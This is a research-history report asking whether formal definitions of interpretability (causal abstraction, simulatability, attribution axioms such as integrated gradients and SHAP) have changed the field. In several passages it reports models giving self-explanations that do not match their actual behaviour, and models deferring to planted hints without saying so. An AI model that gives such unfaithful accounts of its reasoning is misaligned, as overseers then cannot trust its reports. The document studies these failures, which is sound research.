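# Have formal definitions of interpretability changed interpretability research?

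## What a formal definition is, and what would count as changing research

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what trained AI models compute and why they behave as they do. Its researchers have produced heat maps over images, labels for individual parts of a model, and diagrams of small internal mechanisms, among other things. Since about 2016 they have also produced formal definitions, which state what counts as an explanation, or as an interpretable model, precisely enough that researchers can determine by proof or measurement whether a given case qualifies. Whether these definitions have affected the other work is a historical question, and answering it requires some vocabulary and a standard of evidence.

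People use even the field's name loosely. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), ten of fifteen practitioners used "explainability" for explanations of a model's outputs and "interpretability" for an understanding of its internal workings. Other people use the two words interchangeably. This report uses "interpretability" for both.

### Networks, and what researchers do with them

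A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to reduce errors on examples. The formula is arranged in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before it and passes one number on. The numbers that a network computes at an intermediate layer for a given input are its activations.

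Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a network small enough to work by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Two neurons sit in the middle:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. On the input (0, 1), the activations are −0.34 and 0.94, so the expression equals −1.2 and the output is "false". On (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, so it equals 0.08 and the output is "true". The network's output is correct for all four possible inputs.

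Large language models do arithmetic of the same general kind with billions of weights or more. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in an obvious sense, we already know every low-level fact about such a model, but a list of those facts doesn't help a person understand it. Full access does let researchers change values inside the model as it runs. For example, setting $h_1$ to 1.34 during the run on (0, 1) changes the total to 0.48, which flips the answer to "true". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard method, which is to overwrite some activations with values saved from a run on a different input and observe the output. Ablation is the wider term for removing or replacing part of an input or network to see what changes.

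Some methods don't try to explain a model's internal workings. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, usually by comparison with a neutral "baseline" input such as an all-black image. For a picture, the scores form a heat map, or saliency map. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) imagine a doctor using attributions to see which part of a scan led to a recommendation, and a developer using them for debugging.

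A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular task. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced several in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One neuron detects cars because its incoming weights make it respond to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. A researcher can read this algorithm off the weights, then test it by predicting what editing them will do. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the language model Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It first activated components representing Texas, then answered "Austin". When the researchers swapped in the components for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

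Circuits are easiest to read when each neuron responds to one feature, but many neurons seem to respond to several. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic, and they suggested that networks spread features over shared neurons to fit more of them in, an arrangement they named superposition. One popular response is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active units that people can label. Researchers then study those units instead of the neurons. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, reversed position in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field misread the original evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly.

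### Wishes, definitions, conditions and metrics

None of these activities requires anyone to say what an explanation is. Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and wrote that "at present, interpretability has no formal technical meaning," although papers regularly claimed to have achieved it. He considered whether everybody agreed on a meaning that nobody had managed to write down, but concluded that the term was ill-defined. His best example is the common belief that linear models, which just add up weighted inputs, are more interpretable than deep networks. The belief holds if "interpretable" means that we understand the training procedure, since we can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution. But if it means that a person could step through the whole calculation, a linear model with enough inputs isn't interpretable. Lipton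 proposed that any claim about interpretability should first fix a definition.

Many statements that look like definitions are not formal ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". This is reasonable as a goal, but two people who disagree about whether a decision tree with five hundred nodes meets it can't settle the question by calculation. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, give a more structured definition, in which to interpret is to turn one explanation into a more understandable one, but it still depends on the informal word "understandable".

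Numbering a definition does not make it formal either. *GFGE* (2026) has a numbered "Definition 1", which defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, but it gives no way to measure that degree. Even a definition in mathematical notation can leave its key term unexplained. Sundararajan and colleagues begin with a "Definition 1" of attribution as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of input $x_i$ to the prediction. This specifies the format of an answer but not what counts as a "contribution", which is determined by the axioms that follow.

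For a definition that does decide cases, take constructive causal abstraction, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues state it. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a network, $\mathcal{H}$ a simple algorithm that supposedly explains it, and $\tau$ an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under that alignment exactly when, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some activations $I$ to values $i$,

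$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x)).$$

Making a change inside the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same outcome as translating the change and then making it inside the algorithm.

The toy network shows how the definition can rule out a proposed explanation. The obvious algorithm stores the first input, stores the second, and outputs "true" if both stored values are true. Suppose someone proposes that the network stores the first input in $h_1$ and the second in $h_2$. If we run the network on (0, 1) but copy in the value of $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1), the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false". The matching change to the algorithm replaces its first stored value with "true". The second is already "true", so the algorithm outputs "true". This single mismatch makes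 the proposal wrong under the definition, even though the network and the algorithm agree on every ordinary input. A critic can dispute the definition or try another alignment, but can't dispute the arithmetic.

A metric turns a yes-or-no question into a score. The metric for this definition is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of these copy-in experiments in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The toy network has four possible inputs to run on and four to copy $h_1$ from, which makes sixteen experiments. Its output matches the prediction in fifteen of them, so it doesn't meet the definition but has an IIA of 94%. Geiger and colleagues reasonably use the graded version because the exact relation rarely holds in practice, but researchers must then choose how high a score is high enough, because the definition doesn't set a threshold. Other metrics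 aren't based on a definition. Sparsity, meaning how few parts a model uses, is easy to count, but Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few input features with one that uses few stored examples.

A necessary condition is weaker than a definition, since it can only rule things out. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed that if a heat map explains what a network learned, replacing the learned weights with random ones ought to change the map. A method whose maps stay the same fails the test. Passing proves very little, because a program that scrambled the weights into a pattern of random dots would also pass. Similarly, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an explanation usually needs faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes, but that a faithful explanation can still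 be too coarse to be useful.

Much of what people loosely call a definition of explanation is a metric or a necessary condition. These still belong in the history, because an exact condition can rule out a method just as a full definition can. But they should be labeled as metrics or conditions, so that a method that passes one check isn't mistaken for one that meets a definition.

### Three tests, and the evidence each one needs

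When Doshi-Velez and Kim called for formal notions of interpretability, they had fairness and privacy in mind as precedents. Researchers in both fields had formalised their criteria, and rigorous work had flourished. Not everyone expects interpretability to follow. In *EIS II*, a 2023 essay, the researcher Stephen Casper calls interpretability a means to an end, interchangeable with any other tool for understanding or fixing a model, and says he has stopped caring about any particular definition. In 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues found no consensus on what an explanation is, and only 11% of the papers they surveyed formally defined the objective. But a definition can affect research without being universally accepted. It could guide the design of a method, settle a disagreement, or expose a bad method, and each of these would leave a different kind of evidence.

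A definition can guide a method's design only if it comes before the method. The researchers' own account of how they arrived at the method is further evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues say explicitly that their axioms guided the design of their attribution method, integrated gradients. This is real but limited evidence, because researchers write papers after the work is done, and a tidy derivation may be a reconstruction. The axioms and the method also appeared in the same paper, so publication dates can't show which came first, and the researchers note that their formula corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that economists had known since 1974.

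The evidence that a definition changed research is stronger when the method visibly depends on the definition. For example, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used existing theory about when a network implements an algorithm to build a search procedure called distributed alignment search. The theory supplies the procedure's objective, which is to adjust an alignment between the network and the algorithm until copy-in experiments on the network match the algorithm's predictions.

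*Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, shows that one mathematical language can express activation patching, sparse autoencoders, integrated gradients and many other techniques. This may well be useful, because a common language can reveal that two methods compute the same thing or that one of them rests on an unstated assumption. But it is not evidence that the theory guided those methods, since most of them would exist in the same form without it. Integrated gradients, for instance, dates from 2017, and Sundararajan and colleagues credit its design to axioms they had identified themselves. Distributed alignment search, which is also on the list, did draw on the theory, so influence has to be judged method by method. Similarly, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) presents its definition as subsuming several earlier informal ones. That is a claim about how general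 the definition is, and it leaves open whether the definition has influenced research. If a redescription later leads someone to a new method, that later method can count as evidence of influence.

A definition settles a disagreement only if the dispute is already on record, both sides accept the terms, there is a result, and the losing side then shows some sign of changing its position. The dispute over the neuron for cats and cars has no such terms. In 2020 Olah and colleagues explicitly said that the neuron was not responding to "some subtle shared feature". According to the *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now contends that it responds to a V shape common to cats and cars, and Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch. The 2020 glossary describes a polysemantic feature as one that responds to "multiple unrelated latent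 variables" but gives no test for "unrelated", so both sides can accept every measurement of the neuron and still disagree. Exact terms don't guarantee agreement, though. Moshkovitz and colleagues blame some long-running disputes on several precise tests of faithfulness that give conflicting results.

To expose a bad method, a paper has to state a requirement and show that a method already in use fails it. Adebayo and colleagues required heat maps to change when the network is randomised, and found that those from two existing methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however much of the network they randomised. The next thing to look for is whether other groups use the check, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs it on a newly proposed method. The verdict also has to hold up against later criticism. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found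 that the outcome depends on the task the network was trained for, and that Guided BackProp passes a modified version of the check.

A visible change in practice after a formal result would be the most convincing evidence for any of the three, but it is also the easiest to misread. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks towards problems with a more direct bearing on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a comparable shift at Anthropic, citing the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing it down. Those reasons are practical and include no theorem. A change that follows a definition therefore proves little unless the people who changed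 course say the two are connected. This standard will probably miss some real influence, since researchers can absorb a definition without ever citing it, but counting every change that happens to follow a definition would be worse.

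## Simulatability: can someone predict what the model will do?

In 2016, Lipton found no agreed meaning of interpretability and proposed several narrower ones, the strictest of which was simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the prediction. The toy network with two middle neurons is simulatable because it needs only four multiplications, four additions or subtractions and a check of the sign, but a language model with billions of weights needs far too many calculations for a person to step through.

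For anything in between, someone has to decide what to count and how long is reasonable. A decision tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions on every path has more than a million end points. A person can follow any single prediction in twenty steps but can't hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggested two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work of making a prediction. He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought that the limits of human cognition kept the ambiguity within several orders of magnitude. Once someone has made both choices, they can apply the definition to particular models, and a compact neural network can be more simulatable than a very deep decision tree.

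Most later work measures a weaker form of simulatability, based on two experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim described in 2017. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, correct or not. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Neither task requires the person to follow the model's calculations, so the measure is no longer tied to the model's mechanism. Researchers can therefore apply it to deep networks, which fail Lipton's version outright, and use it to score explanations.

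### The score, and how a leak inflates it

The usual score is a subtraction:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

Suppose an observer correctly predicts a model's decision on 60 of 100 loan applications without explanations, and on 75 with them. The gain is 15 points. The score without explanations matters because people can often guess what a model will do unaided, especially if the model is usually right and they know the right answer themselves.

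An explanation can raise this score without explaining anything. If it ends with "so the model refused the loan", the observer only has to read to the end. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for models that write their explanations in ordinary language. They first check whether the observer can name the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. If so, the explanation leaks. They then compute the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and take the plain average of the two:

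$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

In the loan example, suppose 70 of the 100 explanations leak. On those, the observer goes from 42 correct predictions to all 70, a gain of 40 percentage points. On the other 30, which are misleading, the observer drops from 18 correct to 5, a loss of about 43 points. The totals are still 60 and 75, but the adjusted score is about −1.7 instead of +15.

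The correction keeps the leaking cases because good explanations often leak too. The researchers estimate that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The averaging keeps the larger group from dominating the score. On the sentence task, one model's explanations let the observer predict its output 93.72% of the time, but its adjusted score was −15.83 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the observer. Human explanations scored 4.31 on the same task.

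### What happened when people took the test

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran what they describe as the first human tests to isolate the effect of explanations on simulatability. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course, and collected 2,166 predictions about two models. One model judged whether movie reviews were positive, and the other judged from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations attached and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted what the model would do with an edited version of an input, which is easier to score than asking people to invent the edit. The model was wrong on half the cases in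 each test, so a student who always gave the correct label would score 50%.

The study covered five kinds of explanation. LIME gives each feature a weight by fitting a weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one input. Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction almost always stays the same. The other three showed a similar known example (the prototype method), showed a series of edits that flips the prediction, or combined all four methods. Only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.25 points, and prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.53. The paper makes twenty comparisons on overlapping data, so about one would pass the 5% threshold by luck. The confidence intervals typically extend nine or ten points either way, so the results don't rule out that the other methods help.

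In one failed case, the review model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive but rated an edited version as negative. The edits included replacing "bittersweet" with "teary". Anchor's explanation of the original rating was the single word "bittersweet", which doesn't help anyone predict the rating once that word is gone. After seeing explanations, students made only 7 correct predictions out of 13 about the edited review.

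Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. These ratings didn't predict whether the students would answer correctly. For movie reviews, the estimated effect of raising a rating from 4 to 5 was between a 2.9 percentage point fall and a 5.2 point rise in the chance of a correct prediction. The combined explanations were among the best rated, but on census data they raised accuracy by 0.33 percentage points.

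Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested something closer to Lipton's original idea. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The experiments varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants saw its formula or only its output. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they didn't follow its advice any more closely. People who could see a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. So a display that makes a model easy to simulate can also make its errors harder to catch, and catching errors is one of the main reasons for wanting interpretability.

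### When a language model replaced the person

Human tests are slow. When Hase, Zhang and colleagues checked their adjusted score by hand, three of them had to produce 1,800 responses to cover less than 1% of the data. For the rest they used T5, a language model, as the observer. Its judgements about which explanations leaked correlated fairly well with theirs (0.53), but its case-by-case scores correlated less well (0.29). By 2023 language models had become better substitutes for human observers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) found that on one set of questions GPT-4 agreed with human observers about as often as they agreed with each other. It then became practical to run simulation tests on thousands of explanations, or hundreds of thousands.

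OpenAI applied forward simulation to individual neurons instead of a whole model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), GPT-4 first receives passages on which a neuron is highly active, with the activation marked for each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then receives only that description and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. Finally, the researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

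Suppose a neuron's real activations on the five words "The very red fox slept" are 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0. From the description "colour words", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.97. From "animals", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives a correlation of zero. Bills and colleagues scored descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A little over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

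Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses yes-or-no questions about the units of sparse autoencoders. In detection, a judge model reads a unit's description and decides which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, some words in the passages are highlighted, and the judge decides whether those words activated the unit. Fuzzing is a more specific test because it checks the description against particular words. If a unit responds to "red" but mostly in stories about foxes, the description "stories about foxes" could do well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

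Scores like these are now routine. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of eight measures for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes a detection-style score. Researchers also give automatically written descriptions to AI agents that investigate other models. But the scores only measure how well a description predicts when a unit is active, not what the unit does to the rest of the network, and descriptions can score highly even on untrained networks.

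Another test of the descriptions is whether they help anyone predict the whole model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a pipeline that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to see which changes affect it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misreported the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave a predictor model the original transcript and a claim such as "renaming the parameters would change the answer", and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some predictors could also look up the most active autoencoder units, with their descriptions, or use one of two other tools that turn activations into text. None of the tools improved predictions over reading the transcript alone. This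 held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit did change the behaviour.

A more basic problem with using language models as observers is that they can often predict the explained model's answers without an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reran an existing automated test in which half the cases were the model's mistakes, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Observers given only a task description and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they matched at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Adding explanations helped little.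 On a task that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, two explanation methods earned the same average score of 0.712, although one described "dentist" with terms like "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and the other with "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor".

One possible fix is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the observer has to learn what they mean. Poché and colleagues then tried a dummy explanation that gives only the hidden name, such as "surgeon", and it outscored every real method. This is the same leak as in 2020, and they recommend that every such test include a deliberately leaking explanation and more of the model's errors.

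### Models that explain themselves

Chatbots explain their own answers on request, and simulation offers a way to check those explanations without knowing what happened inside. If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues turned this into a score called precision. They collected follow-up questions, kept the ones whose answers a reader could infer from the explanation, and counted how often the model answered as expected:

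$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inferable questions on which the model answers as expected}}{\text{all inferable questions}}.$$

GPT-4, for instance, explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Precision for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was around 80% on yes-or-no questions. Having the model reason before answering, rather than justify its answer afterwards, made no clear difference. How convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to its precision (a correlation of about 0.01), so training models to please human raters may not make their explanations more accurate.

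Precision has no baseline, however, and a reader might have guessed many of those answers anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put the baseline back and divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

The loan observer who went from 60% to 75% gained 15 of a possible 40 points, for a normalised score of 37.5%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in age. The observers were other language models, and explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalised scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%, so at best explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. But roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma,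 GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

These gains could come from the model's self-knowledge, or any sensible explanation might help. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. That is fairly good evidence of some self-knowledge, but explanations from unrelated models still gave about nine-tenths of the benefit.

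People gained much less in a smaller study, Hong and Roth's (2026) *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Strong language-model judges gained about 15 points and weak ones about 30, although part of this may reflect how often they guessed. On the questions that people also answered, the judges' yes-or-no predictions matched the human's only about 60% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the close agreement that Chen and colleagues reported, and it suggests that researchers need to check for each new task whether a language model can stand in for a person.

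### Prediction without the mechanism

A common complaint about simulatability is that one can predict a model's outputs without knowing how it works. For example, the failed proposal about the toy network, with one input stored in $h_1$ and the other in $h_2$, scores perfectly on simulatability even though the copy-in experiment ruled it out. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also conclude that being able to predict the outputs is essential but not enough. Their "inference equivariance" is a symmetry version of simulatability. Hong and Roth note that an explanation can help people predict a model and still be an after-the-fact story.

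One reply is to accept the point and narrow the claim. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and explicitly not as an account of the internal computation. This definition is consistent, and a claim about behaviour may be all that matters to a bank customer or a doctor. But the score then gives no information about circuits.

Mayne and colleagues reply, more ambitiously, that an explanation that supports correct predictions across many related inputs has probably captured the model's real criteria for deciding. This seems right when the rival explanations predict different outputs for some of those inputs. If a model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode but gives income as the reason, comparing applicants with the same income and different postcodes will show that the explanation is wrong. But no set of inputs can distinguish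 two mechanisms that always give the same output. To distinguish them, the observer would have to predict what happens after someone overwrites $h_1$, which would amount to a test of causal abstraction with a person making the predictions.

Someone could do all the arithmetic for a small network and still have no idea what it was for. This is a problem for Lipton's original version, even though it seems to avoid the complaint because anyone who steps through every calculation has followed the mechanism.

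### What the definition has changed

There is a good case that simulatability has guided the design of methods. In 2020 Hase, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write explanations that helped an observer predict its outputs, with a penalty for explanations that leaked the output. With their more stable training method, however, only one of four changes in the leakage-adjusted score was statistically significant. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It rewards a model for written reasoning from which an observer can predict the model's answer to a changed question. If a prompt contains the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", the model may still defer to the professor, but its reasoning has to reveal whether it did. When the reasoning fails the test, the model rewrites it and trains on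 the successful version. The reward implements the earlier definition of simulatability in code, so the method clearly depends on that definition.

Training improved the detection of planted hints by 35 points but raised the observer's accuracy on general follow-up questions by only 2, and the improvement didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict the effects of edits found in real conversations and saw broader transfer, including to planted hints that the models had not trained on. Peter Hase co-wrote both 2020 papers and helped develop the 2026 method, which makes the influence easy to trace but also suggests that it depends partly on a few people.

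Simulatability has been better at exposing bad evaluation practices than bad explanation tools. Hase and Bansal; Hase, Zhang and colleagues; and Chen and colleagues all found that people's ratings of explanations failed to track how much the explanations helped with prediction. The 2020 work on leaks also found no correlation between the adjusted score and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human text then commonly used to grade explanations. No-explanation baselines have spread too, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses one to compare written-out feature attributions with models' own rationales. Researchers mostly haven't abandoned the tools that did poorly. Poché and colleagues still used LIME to represent feature attribution in 2026, and Karvonen and colleagues don't conclude from their null result that sparse autoencoders have failed. They point out that the same kinds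 of tools have helped to uncover behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models, and that the missing connections may be in the activations but need better tools to extract them.

There is less evidence that simulatability has helped settle disagreements. Researchers dispute whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves, and both sides measure it by prediction. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanations. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and found that each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. These results could both be correct, because the first study compares explanations from existing models and the second compares models after special training. Neither group has therefore had to abandon its conclusion.

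## Axioms for feature attribution

Simulation tests can show whether a feature attribution helps people predict a model's behavior, but not what score each feature should get. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experiment that could determine the right scores, but couldn't think of one that separated errors in the attribution from other causes. If a researcher scrambles the highest-scoring pixels and the output barely changes, the attribution may be wrong, but the model may also be flawed, or may be responding oddly to an image unlike any in its training data. So they started from axioms, properties that any acceptable attribution should have, and looked for a method that satisfies them.

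### Integrated gradients

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" starts with two axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Implementation invariance requires that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output on every input, even if they compute it differently.

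Most methods at the time broke one of the two axioms. The simplest uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. For example, a network might have a single input $x$ and an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, only $x$ can have caused the change in output, but it gets no credit because the gradient at 2 is zero. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through the network one layer at a time, avoid this problem but break implementation invariance.

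Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms. It moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives $x$ a score of 1.

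Other methods satisfy these two axioms as well, so Sundararajan and colleagues needed more to single theirs out:

- Completeness: the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
- Dummy: a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal scores.

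A path method adds up gradients along a route that runs from the baseline to the input without doubling back. To support their uniqueness claim, they argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, dummy and linearity, and that among path methods only the straight line preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths can also satisfy the axioms.

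Later work found counterexamples to both steps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses the model $x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The counterexample follows a route through (0, 1) and (1, 1) before turning back to the input. This method satisfies all four axioms, but its scores are 1 and −1, which no path method or average of path methods could give if the paths never turn back. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes other paths that preserve symmetry but defends the straight line as the simplest choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the result with different axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). In one version, integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry and gives the same scores after a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit,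 though the user still has to choose the baseline.

### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reached a different formula from similar axioms. They considered additive methods, which explain a prediction with a sum

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. Six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, have this form. Lundberg and Lee then required three properties:

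- Local accuracy: when every feature of the input is present, the sum equals the model's output.
- Missingness: a missing feature gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score doesn't fall.

Only one set of scores satisfies all three:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

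Here the value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each feature the average change in output from adding it. Game theorists call these scores Shapley values and use them to divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP.

The theorem covers only additive methods, and only after someone has chosen the value function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this choice matters. Suppose a loan model uses income and ignores postcode, but postcode is a good guide to income. A conditional value function averages the output over applicants who share the known values, so it gives postcode some credit. An interventional one fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, so it gives postcode none. Both produce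 Shapley values. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, found serious problems with both. The conditional version requires modelling how all the features relate to each other, and the interventional version runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur.

Even so, the axioms guided the design of new methods. LIME's designers chose by rule of thumb how much weight its fit should give to each altered input. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the same kind of fit return Shapley values. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, needs fewer runs of the model than earlier Shapley estimates of similar accuracy. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), which they co-wrote, shows that the existing way of scoring individual predictions by tree-based models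 violates consistency, because it can lower a feature's score when the model changes to rely more on that feature. The paper offers a Shapley-based replacement.

Two methods can each satisfy a list of good axioms and still disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley formula gives half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

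### Half the credit each

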